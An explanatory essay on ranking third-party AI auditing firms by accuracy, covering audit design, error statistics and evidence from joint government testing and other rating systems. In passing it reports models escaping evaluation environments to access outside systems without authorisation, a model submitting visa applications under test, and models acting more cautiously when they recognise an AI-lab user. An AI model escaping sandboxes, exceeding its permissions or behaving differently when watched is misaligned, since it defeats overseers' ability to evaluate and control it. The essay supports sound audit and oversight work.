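# Ranking third-party AI auditing firms when ground truth is only partly known

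## What AI auditing firms do and why their accuracy is hard to judge

In a third-party AI audit, an outside organisation (the auditing firm) examines an AI system or the company that built it (the developer) and reports its conclusions. People usually compare this to financial auditing, where an accounting firm inspects a company's books and signs a statement that investors rely on without seeing the books themselves. Regulators, insurers and corporate customers would like to rely on AI audits in the same way, but they need to know which firms tend to be right, and at present nobody seems able to tell them.

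Terms for this work are still used loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" to cover assessing, evaluating, auditing or verifying AI systems by outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, limited to the most capable ("frontier") systems. Auditors verify developers' claims about safety and security, and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. That access matters a lot because anyone can test a public chatbot, but an auditor in this sense also reads internal records, interviews staff and looks inside the model.

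### What an audit produces and who sells one

In some audits, the firm reports whether a developer's claim is true, such as the claim that its safeguards block requests for help with a biological weapon. Others produce a list of problems, like the report of a penetration tester, someone a company hires to break into its own computers. An insurer might prefer a risk rating, a single grade that it can use to set a premium. Many audits will combine all three.

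Most such products can be broken down, with some loss of detail, into yes/no questions, such as whether a given safeguard fails under a stated test. Each question is a check, and a firm's report that a check has revealed a problem is a flag.

Two audit verdicts with the same wording can rest on very different amounts of work. To show the difference, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how risky the system is. At the lower levels, the auditing firm relies heavily on information from the developer, while at the highest it can rule out any significant deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues judge that the best current practice reaches only level 1 and that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

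Several kinds of organisation sell AI audits. The big accounting firms and cybersecurity assessors such as Schellman have AI practices. Research organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce test models for dangerous abilities and odd behaviour. Other firms specialise in a single question. *Best AI Bias Audit Services*, a buyers' directory by Savides, covers firms that look for bias in recruiting software. The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, and the start-up AIUC have begun to sell a joint product that pairs a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

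These organisations are good at different things, which makes them hard to rank. An accountant knows how to test whether a company follows its own procedures but may know little about how a language model misbehaves, while a research lab may have the opposite strengths. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because any role without one goes unaudited.

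### Why buyers want a ranking now

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, the accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
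- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing from outside;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord had no dates until the White House added some in early December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a board committee meeting by the end of January. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The six companies therefore have a few weeks to choose an auditor in a market with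 no record of which firms do the job well.

They also have no official definition of a qualified supplier. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore honour the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. The complaint seems right, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably benefit from a rule that favoured accredited assessors. Krywko, a journalist with no such stake, had reported two weeks before the accord that no standard exists for a rigorous audit.

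Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028. A developer is large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the Act the first state law to mandate such audits. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

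The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements for safety frameworks, the published protocols a developer uses to manage catastrophic risk. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, assess internal controls, explain the method and name the people who did the work. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

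On quality, the act calls for "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. This tests staffing, so a firm with an excellent team could pass even if it were poor at finding problems. Nobody would know, because there is no record of how well firms find them. The act also calls for audits in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has yet written these for AI.

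The developer may also redact the report that outsiders see to protect trade secrets or security, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. A regulator who wanted to compare firms by their reports would therefore see only what developers had left in.

Other governments are working on rules for who may become an AI auditor. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures, one to develop standards for auditors and one to create a state registry and bar unregistered firms from auditing, along with a Virginia study of licensing. DLA Piper mentions a draft federal bill that would license auditors nationally. A licence sets a minimum standard but does not help a buyer choose among the firms that meet it.

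### What "partly known" means

The ground truth of a check is its correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. In a financial audit of a shop, someone could in principle find it by counting the stock again. In an audit of an AI system, some correct answers are about as easy to find, while others cannot be found.

When a firm reports an exploit, a sequence of inputs that gets past a safeguard, another team can check it by running the same inputs. But Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that an AI system may respond differently to the same input from one run to the next, because someone has updated the model or changed its settings, or just by chance. If an exploit works on average once in 50 attempts, a team that tries it ten times will see nothing in about 82% of cases (0.98 to the tenth power), and might wrongly conclude that the firm made it up. With enough attempts, though,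 the team can find out whether the exploit works. The truth is also known when an organiser has deliberately planted the flaw in a test system.

Incidents sometimes reveal the ground truth. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and then got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports another Anthropic incident, in which a model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. If an auditing firm had certified that those test environments were sealed off, the incidents would have shown that it was wrong. But this evidence comes late, and it can only show that a certification was wrong. A year without an incident might mean that the safeguards worked, or that nobody attacked them.

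Nobody can yet confirm the claim buyers care about most, that a system has no dangerous behaviour. If a firm runs 3,000 independent trials of a safeguard and sees no failure, the trials still don't firmly rule out a true failure rate of one in 1,000, because a safeguard with that rate would pass them all about 5% of the time. On a service that handles a million requests of the kind tested each day, that rate would mean about 1,000 failures a day.

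The arithmetic also assumes that the system behaves the same under test as it does in use. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Newer models no longer do, so this recognition is harder for an auditor to notice.

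Other checks depend on judgement. For the Illinois audit, auditors have to assess the "designation and empowerment" of senior staff responsible for safety. Two competent people could read the same minutes, interview the same managers and disagree about whether a safety chief has real power, and no experiment would show which of them was right. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate conclusion may mislead within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems.

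Ground truth is known only partly and unevenly, because it is much easier to prove that a problem exists than that none does. Someone who investigates every flag in a firm's report can learn what share were right, but the report doesn't show which problems the firm missed.

This is why a clean report is hard to interpret. If a system has three real problems, a weak firm that finds each one only three times in ten will miss all three about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34), assuming its chances on each problem are unrelated. A strong firm that finds each problem eight times in ten will miss all three less than once in a hundred audits. A customer who receives a report with no findings, and does not know which kind of firm wrote it, cannot tell whether the system is sound or the audit was weak. The audit's scope may also have been narrow. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that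 accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

### Measuring accuracy if the answers were known

Suppose the correct answer to every check in an audit is known. In this invented example, an insurer commissions a comparison of three firms, and each examines the same systems and answers the same 200 checks. Of these checks, 40 involve a real problem and the other 160 do not.

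| | Real problems flagged | Real problems missed | Sound checks flagged | Sound checks left unflagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 32 | 8 | 16 | 144 | 80% | 90% |
| Firm B | 24 | 16 | 8 | 152 | 60% | 95% |
| Firm C | 36 | 4 | 40 | 120 | 90% | 75% |

Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a firm flags, which is 32 out of 40 for Firm A. Specificity is the share of checks with no real problem to find that the firm leaves unflagged, which is 144 out of 160 for Firm A. Prevalence is the share of all checks where there is a real problem to find, here 40 out of 200, or 20%. It depends on the systems under audit, not on the firm.

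Judging a firm takes two numbers because a single accuracy score doesn't show how many real problems the firm misses. Firms A and B each answer 176 of the 200 checks correctly, so both have an accuracy of 88%, although B misses twice as many real problems as A. Firm C finds the most real problems but scores 78%, which is lower than the 80% a firm would score by never flagging anything.

Prevalence also affects the share of a firm's flags that are right. For Firm A, that share is two thirds (32 of 48). If Firm A applied the same skill to a more careful developer, where only 10 of 200 checks hide a problem, it would on average find 8 of the problems and raise 19 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its flags would be right. Anyone who judged firms by this share would score Firm A lower because its client had fewer problems, even though its skill had not changed.

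The insurer, of course, does not have the table. From Firm A it gets 48 flags. The expected share of flagged checks is

prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity),

which here is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24, or 48 checks in 200. But there are three unknowns in that line and only one observed number. Forty-eight flags would fit just as well if the systems held 60 real problems, of which Firm A had found 40, and it had raised 8 false alarms. Its sensitivity would then be 67% instead of 80%. Nothing in one firm's flag count can decide between these stories.

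### What anyone publishes today

A search in December 2026 turns up several lists of AI auditing firms that a buyer could use to collect names, but none appears to score accuracy. TechVendorIndex's *Best AI Governance and Trust Consulting Firms 2026* compares 32 consultancies by review ratings and gives Deloitte, PwC and KPMG the same rating, 4.0. The AI Act Directory's *AI Audit & Assessment* presents 85 vendors as an "independent ranking", but its first entries are in alphabetical order, and several of them sell compliance software. QA Madness, a software-testing company, lists itself first in its own comparison table of AI testing vendors.

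Brundage and colleagues first recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund analysis of the quantity and quality of audits and auditors, and make the results public. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation, modelled on the PCAOB, the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Some of the support for this oversight comes from within the industry, since several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems.

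Agreement between firms that examine the same evidence can be measured without knowing the correct answers. How much it reveals about accuracy depends on an assumption that statisticians call conditional independence. Under this assumption, once the correct answer to a check is fixed, one firm's error does not make another's more or less likely. The firms' verdicts would still be related, because firms A and B both tend to flag real problems. They would jointly flag about 20 of the 200 checks, against about 8 if their flags were entirely unrelated.

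Firm A misses 8 of the 40 real problems. If B's mistakes are independent of A's, then B, with its sensitivity of 60%, should catch about 5 of those 8, which makes a second audit worth paying for. But if both firms run the same public test suites, B may miss all 8 too. The two reports would then agree more closely without making the insurer any safer. Auditors of AI systems in particular could share errors. For example, if a model becomes cautious whenever the user appears to work at an AI lab, every firm that tests it from such an account could reach the same wrong answer.

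## Choosing what to score

Whoever organises the comparison should decide what counts as a good audit before collecting any data, because that choice can determine which firm ranks first. The insurer in the earlier example mostly wants firms that find problems, but a firm could fairly ask for credit for judging how serious a problem is, or for admitting what it didn't test.

### Reports, problems and checks

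The whole report is the most natural thing to score, because that is what a customer buys. Scoring it also suits the way risks arise. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", where an auditor examines one component and treats the result as a verdict on the whole system or company. But there are too few reports to compare firms reliably this way. Suppose one firm's overall verdicts are right 80% of the time and another's 60%. If each audits five developers, the weaker firm will get at least as many verdicts right as the stronger one more than a third of the time.

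Instead, the organiser could count the problems each firm lists. This rewards firms for finding problems that nobody thought to ask about. For example, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But one firm may report as a single flaw what another reports as five. A list of problems also leaves out everything the firm examined and correctly found sound, so nobody can calculate the firm's specificity.

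With checks, every firm answers the same yes/no questions, of which there can be hundreds. The questions can come from the developer's claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims. For example, a claim that a monitor catches sabotage could become a dozen checks, one for each kind of sabotage. But checks cover only what the organiser thought of. It seems best to score checks and keep a separate list of unexpected discoveries, which the organiser can investigate and turn into checks for the next round.

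### Which qualities to measure

Sensitivity and specificity measure detection and false alarms. Most buyers will care about these first, but an audit can be good or bad in other ways.

An organiser may want to score the severity rating that a firm gives to each problem. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, describe how their auditing firm, Eticas, converts the rate at which a model leaks personal data into a severity from 0 to 5. The top severity starts at a leak rate of 60% if a user typed the data into the conversation. It starts at 30% if the model memorised the data in training, because the user doesn't know the model has it. Another firm could choose different thresholds without being wrong, so the organiser has to supply the scale and score how well firms apply it.

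Firms may also say how confident they are in each flag. A firm is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the flags it calls 90% certain turn out to be right. Good calibration helps a buyer decide which flags to investigate first, but measuring it takes many known answers. With only 20 flags at 90% confidence, a perfectly calibrated firm would still get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time.

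Repeatability means that a firm would reach the same verdict if it did the work again. Chance alone can prevent this. The earlier exploit works once in 50 attempts on average. If a firm makes ten attempts and flags the exploit when any of them succeeds, a repeat audit would reach a different verdict about 30% of the time. With 200 attempts, this falls to about 3.5%. Repeatability is no substitute for accuracy, because a firm that never flags anything is perfectly repeatable.

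Clarity about scope is the easiest quality to score, because the organiser needs only the report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators specify why they developed a test, what it examines and the contexts to which the results apply. A clearly stated scope can still be too narrow for the audit to be useful. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools appears to have had too narrow a scope to change employers' behaviour much.

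### Producing evidence and judging it

Auditing firms do two different jobs. They produce new evidence, for example by attacking a safeguard themselves, and they judge whether evidence supplied by the developer supports the developer's conclusions. Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls these "fact generation" and "evidence analysis", and finds it weird that papers on AI auditing so often fail to distinguish them. He suspects that they need very different skills. He also expects developers to produce most of the relevant facts themselves, so the people judging the overall case would gain little from working at the same firm as the people who try to break into the servers.

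Some organisations both evaluate AI models and review developers' reports on the risks of their own models. In the first half of 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, likewise describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm developers' claims and to add independent methods (2025). None of this shows that a firm that is good at one job is also good at the other.

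The organiser can score the two jobs separately, so it doesn't have to settle the argument. For the first job, it gives every firm the same system to test. For the second, it gives them the same file of the developer's results and asks which of the developer's conclusions the file supports. A firm that only reads the file shouldn't lose marks for a flaw the developer kept out of it, unless a careful reader would have noticed the gap.

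### How firms can disagree without either being wrong

ESG ratings score companies on their environmental, social and governance performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ESG ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, while credit ratings correlate at about 0.99. One reason for the gap is that credit raters all predict whether a borrower will default, while ESG raters have no such event to predict.

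Berg and colleagues split the disagreement into three parts:

- Scope: one agency counts something that another leaves out, such as lobbying.
- Measurement: both agencies rate the same thing but use different indicators. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by court cases.
- Weight: the agencies differ on how much each thing matters to the final rating.

To separate the effects of scope, measurement and weight, they sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how each agency combined its category scores into a rating. They attributed to scope the part of the difference between two agencies' ratings that came from categories only one of them covered. They then recalculated both ratings on the shared categories with identical weights, attributing the difference that remained between them to measurement and the rest of the original difference to weight.

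On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. An alternative calculation made scope as important as measurement, but weight mattered little either way. Some of the measurement differences are hard to excuse, because the agencies disagreed even on matters of public record. Their scores on whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board correlated at only 0.59.

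Nobody seems to have done this for AI auditing firms, and the percentages may be very different there, but the three parts carry over easily. Scope differs when one firm looks for stolen model weights and another tests only how the model treats its users. For measurement, Eticas's example uses published results on how often a 2023 version of GPT-4 revealed email addresses from its conversation. It never did when simply asked, but it did 51% of the time after the tester showed it one example of such a leak, and 84% after three. A firm that ran only the first test would report 0% and one that ran only the last would report 84%, and both would be right about what they measured. Firms that agreed on all three numbers could still weight them differently. Averaging them gives 45%, which suggests a moderate problem, whereas Eticas grades by the worst result and gives the model an E, its lowest grade.

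Firms may also treat missing evidence differently. Buck recalls that AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of AI developers, at first rated Google poorly on security because Google disclosed little about it, and that some people at Google DeepMind found the scorecard less credible as a result. Giving low scores for missing evidence encourages disclosure, but a best guess is probably more accurate. The organiser needs one rule for checks that a firm couldn't answer. Otherwise, firms that differ only in policy will appear to differ in accuracy.

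Berg and colleagues consider differences in scope and weight legitimate because users of ratings want different things. They suggest that investors could obtain the underlying data from several agencies and apply their own scope and weights. An organiser of audits can choose the checks, define what counts as a failure and set the weights from the start. If two firms then give opposite answers to the same check on the same version of a system, one of them is wrong.

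Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would make an imperfect measure permanent and companies could learn to manipulate it. A fixed list of checks could have the same problems, so the organiser should change the list between rounds. The organiser should also let auditing firms choose how they look for failures, because the ranking is supposed to measure how well they look.

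*Aggregate Confusion* also found that an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. This "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. An auditing firm that likes a developer might give it the benefit of the doubt on 50 checks at once, so the organiser would learn less about the firm from those 50 verdicts than from 50 spread over several developers.

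### Comparing like with like

A firm that spends a month inside a company has an easier job than one that gets a week with the public chatbot, even if both run the same checks. The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues help to separate such audits. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information than at level 1 and rely less on the company's statements. Missing a problem at level 2 is therefore stronger evidence against a firm than missing the same problem at level 1, so a fair ranking would compare firms only within a level.

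The levels are broad, so the organiser also needs the details of each audit. AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations, calls for many of them. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published it in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped develop the standard, says AEF-1 covers five areas: access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio itself discloses which configurations of a model it could use and for how long, whether the developer paid, and whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

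Suppose two firms test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, and only one of them gets a version without safety filters. That firm will probably find more of the model's dangerous abilities even if its staff are no better. An AEF-1 disclosure would let the organiser see what access each firm had and compare firms with similar access.

Disclosure doesn't make a firm independent. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it can't stop developers from using future access to pressure auditing firms. An organiser who relied on AEF-1 alone could mistake a compromised firm for an unskilled one, since a firm that hopes to be invited back may withhold a flag it could have raised.

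### What a miss and a false alarm cost

Once the comparison is fair, somebody still has to decide how many false alarms are worth putting up with to avoid one missed problem. A missed problem might cost the insurer a large claim, while a false alarm might cost the developer a week of engineers' time. The expected cost per check is

prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm.

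Two more invented firms, D and E, each answer the same number of checks, 400, of which 100 contain a real problem. Firm D flags readily, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Firm E flags less readily, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Missed problems | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm D | 10 | 60 | 70 | 160 |
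| Firm E | 30 | 15 | 45 | 315 |

Each false alarm adds 1 penalty point. E scores much better than D if a miss also adds 1 point, but much worse if a miss adds 10. The firms tie when a miss adds 2.25 points, because D has 20 fewer misses than E and 45 more false alarms.

The ranking also depends on how common problems are. If only 20 of the 400 checks hid a problem, D would miss 2 and raise 76 false alarms, while E would miss 6 and raise 19. If a miss still counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the totals would be 96 for D and 79 for E, so E would now rank first even though neither firm's error rates had changed. A buyer with unusually safe systems may need a different firm from a buyer with ordinary ones.

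### One score or several

A single score is easy to use, and an insurer that has to pick one firm will otherwise combine the numbers itself, perhaps badly. But the score hides the costs that went into it, and whoever sets those costs can determine which firm ranks first. If the organiser had already seen the results for D and E, it could put either of them first by choosing a cost ratio just above or below 2.25.

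The alternative to a single score is a profile, which reports sensitivity, specificity and the other qualities separately, perhaps for each type of risk. Buyers can then decide for themselves how much each kind of error matters. But every firm will advertise whichever number makes it look best, and each number is less certain because it comes from fewer checks.

Published weights solve part of the problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates developers' safety plans, prints a weight beside each criterion. For example, one developer's plan scores 25% for having third parties replicate its evaluations, and that criterion has a 30% weight within its group. A reader who thinks replication matters more can recalculate the score with a higher weight. The organiser of an auditing firm ranking could likewise publish each firm's full profile and a headline score,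 using weights announced in advance. Sometimes the weights won't affect which firm comes first, because one firm is at least as good as its rivals on every measure.

### The insurer's comparison

The insurer now runs a larger comparison of three new firms, again called A, B and C, whose figures replace those in the earlier example. Each firm produces its own evidence, has the same access to the same systems, and answers the same 400 checks. There is a real problem in 100 of them, so prevalence is 25%. The firms' sensitivities are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 respectively, and each has a specificity of 0.90.

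| | Real problems flagged | Real problems missed | False alarms | Total flags | Total cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 80 | 20 | 30 | 110 | 230 |
| Firm B | 70 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 330 |
| Firm C | 60 | 40 | 30 | 90 | 430 |

Because the firms raise equally many false alarms, the right order is A, B, C however heavily we weight misses. Unlike the reader, the insurer doesn't know this. It knows only which checks each firm flagged, and, as in the earlier example, it can't determine from the totals which firm is best.

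## Having several firms audit the same system

The insurer can learn more by comparing the firms' answers check by check. If Firm A flags a safeguard and Firm B does not, the insurer knows that one of them is wrong, but not which one. These comparisons require duplicate audits, in which a second firm audits the same system with equal access and without knowing the first result. A duplicate audit roughly doubles the bill, so the organiser should make sure that any disagreement comes from the firms and not from the conditions they worked under.

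### How to run the comparison

The organiser starts by freezing the system. The developer saves one version of the model with its instructions, safeguards, settings and tools, and every firm tests that copy. For checks on the developer's practices, the organiser collects the policies, minutes and logs on a single date and gives every firm the same file. Without a freeze, the developer could patch a safeguard between two audits and make the second firm look careless. A frozen copy soon goes out of date, but that matters less because the insurer wants to learn about the firms, whose skill presumably changes more slowly than the models.

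Every firm gets the same access, number of days, computing budget and staff to interview. The audits should run in parallel or in random order, since the third firm to interview a safety manager will hear better-rehearsed answers. A buyer choosing between the firms' ordinary packages may want each firm to keep its usual budget, because a firm that normally spends twice as much on computing may deliver a better audit. That comparison would measure the packages rather than the firms' skill.

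No firm should see another's results until all of them have submitted their verdicts. Leaks are most likely to come from the developer, whose staff may mention an earlier finding or become more guarded when the next firm asks about it. If a firm finds something dangerous, though, the developer has to know at once, so the organiser can report it to one person there who has no contact with the other firms. The developer then repairs the live system and leaves the frozen copy unchanged.

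Before testing, each firm registers its methods with the organiser, including how many attempts it will make on each check and when it will stop. Otherwise a firm could stop early on a check it would like the developer to pass. Good attackers adapt as they go, so the plan has to allow changes. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for third-party evaluators from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends that evaluators document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. It also recommends that everyone judge a model's outputs by the same criteria, though the prompts may sometimes differ. The guidance is about comparing models, but the same rule works for firms, which can choose their own attacks as long as they share a definition of success.

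Finally, each firm repeats some of its checks, ideally with different staff who haven't seen the first verdicts. Suppose Firm A and Firm B each reach a different verdict on 10% of their repeated checks. If the two firms had the same chance of flagging each check, they would also disagree with each other 10% of the time. Any disagreement beyond that reflects a lasting difference between them.

### When no firm can audit everything

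With three firms, the insurer can have all of them audit every system. With seven firms and seven systems, that would take 49 audits, and each developer would have to open its records to seven outsiders. A rotating design needs only 21:

| System | Firms that audit it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 7 |
| 5 | 5, 6, 1 |
| 6 | 6, 7, 2 |
| 7 | 7, 1, 3 |

Each firm audits three systems, each system is audited by three firms, and every pair of firms has exactly one system in common. Statisticians call this a balanced incomplete block design. The overlap matters because some systems are harder to audit than others. If firms 1 and 2 had no system in common, firm 1 might look better only because it had audited easier ones. In this design both firms audit system 1, so the organiser can compare them directly on that system, and indirectly through the other firms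 that each overlaps with on other systems.

The saving reduces the number of checks that firms have in common. If each system has 60 checks, every firm answers 180 but shares only 60 with any other firm. A system might also happen to suit one firm's specialists. The organiser should therefore assign the firm numbers by lot and draw them again in the next round. Drawing lots also keeps the organiser from giving a favourite the easy systems.

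### Unequal conditions that pass for unequal skill

The importance of access depends on what the auditor is looking for. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated auditors with small neural networks and jointly varied how far the auditor could see into the model, how many queries it could make and how much computing it could use. They measured detection with a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

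In one task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the model's final yes/no predictions scored about 0.5, however much data or computing power they had. If one firm had only that access and another could see inside the model, the organiser could therefore learn nothing about their skill by comparing them. In another task, auditors had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. Data and computing power mattered more in that task, and seeing inside the model rarely helped.

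When the auditors had to detect lies by language models, access and data could partly substitute for each other. The auditors scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the model's internal layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and a view of one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and a view of one layer.

It seems safer to have all the firms work under the same conditions from the start than to use these figures to correct their scores afterwards. The conversion rate varied between language models. The detectors also did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on, and more access or data sometimes lowered their scores there.

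Firms auditing the same system do not have equal access if one gets a censored copy of the data. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of models that predicted reoffending and healthcare coverage. Although the task was simply to compare a model's results across groups, common ways of anonymising or trimming the data greatly increased the auditors' errors.

Other differences are harder to see because they are in the firm's own software. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined eight sets of cybersecurity questions for AI models. The software for one set cut off models' output at the first line break. One model writes out its reasoning first, so it reached a line break before giving any answer, and its answers came out empty. Correcting this and related settings raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. When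 Berriche and colleagues standardised such choices across all eight sets, nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one set.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found similar faults in their own work. Their program could parse only 44% of one model's answers on a test of truthfulness, and it counted the rest as wrong. Later, while fixing one fault, they introduced another, which they noticed only when they inspected the raw output. They want auditors to publish a log of every such error, because readers can't tell from the final numbers whether anyone looked for them.

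A firm shouldn't lose marks for a faulty program that the organiser supplied. If the firm wrote the program itself, the fault is part of its work, and a customer would suffer from it just as much as from a careless interview. Keeping the raw outputs lets the organiser tell a faulty program from a careless interview.

### When government institutes tested the same models

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean government AI institutes ran something close to a duplicate audit by testing the same model, Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the results of this first joint exercise. On a set of school maths problems, Singapore initially measured an accuracy of 89.9%, against 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The institutes then shared their code and logs, and traced the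 differences to how their programs extracted answers and how much text the model could write. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2%.

On a reading test, the institutes followed the same broad strategy but deliberately wrote their own prompts. Their scores were 73.3 for the UK, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the US, which had spent extra time improving its prompts. If these had been competing firms, the US one would have deserved credit for using its time well, but not for having more of it. The exercise also led the institutes to discuss registering experiments in advance.

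*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third tested AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. In its cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office agreed on baseline settings, and each then varied particular settings while holding the others fixed. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these changes, including new prompts and the removal of a tool, had little effect on success rates. An organiser may therefore not need to standardise every setting, although more capable models could react differently.

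The same exercise shows why firms should repeat checks. Each agent attempted each task ten times. On one set of 79 hacking puzzles, one agent solved 45 of them on some attempts but not others, and the other agent did the same on 39. Two equally good testers who ran each of those puzzles once would often have disagreed about the result. Running ten attempts instead of five reduced the uncertainty only a little.

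UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that agents ran into bugs in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. Every tester who used that environment could have underestimated the agents in the same way, and their agreement would have hidden the mistake.

In the part of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two AI models judged whether agents had behaved safely, and people then judged the same records. The people disagreed with one AI judge about 23% of the time and with the other about 28%. These figures may be too low, because the people could consult the AI judges' verdicts while making their own. Firms in a duplicate audit shouldn't be able to see each other's verdicts while making their own.

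### Food inspectors who saw the same kitchens

The institutes were testing methods rather than people's judgement. The best evidence on judgement comes from restaurant inspections around Seattle. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a trial in which the county health department randomly assigned half of its food safety inspectors to peer review. Pairs of inspectors visited restaurants together, scored violations separately and then discussed their differences. They disagreed 60% of the time, although they had observed identical conditions.

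*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that paired inspectors cited major items of the health code differently in 60% of inspections, even when they agreed about the food risks. This figure counts inspections with any such difference, so it is not a reason to expect auditing firms to disagree on 60% of their checks. A fairly small rate of disagreement on each item can produce it. If an inspection covered 20 items and the pair disagreed on each one 4.5% of the time, independently, they would differ on at least one item in 60% of inspections.

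In an article on Stanford Law School's website, Ho and Elias, who managed the county's food programme, explain that inspectors differed about how serious a risk was and how the code applied to particular circumstances. The federal model code runs to nearly 800 pages, so these differences aren't very surprising. AI auditors have far less written guidance, and some of their disagreements will be about what a check means. A short pilot round would help the organiser find ambiguous checks and reword them before the scores count.

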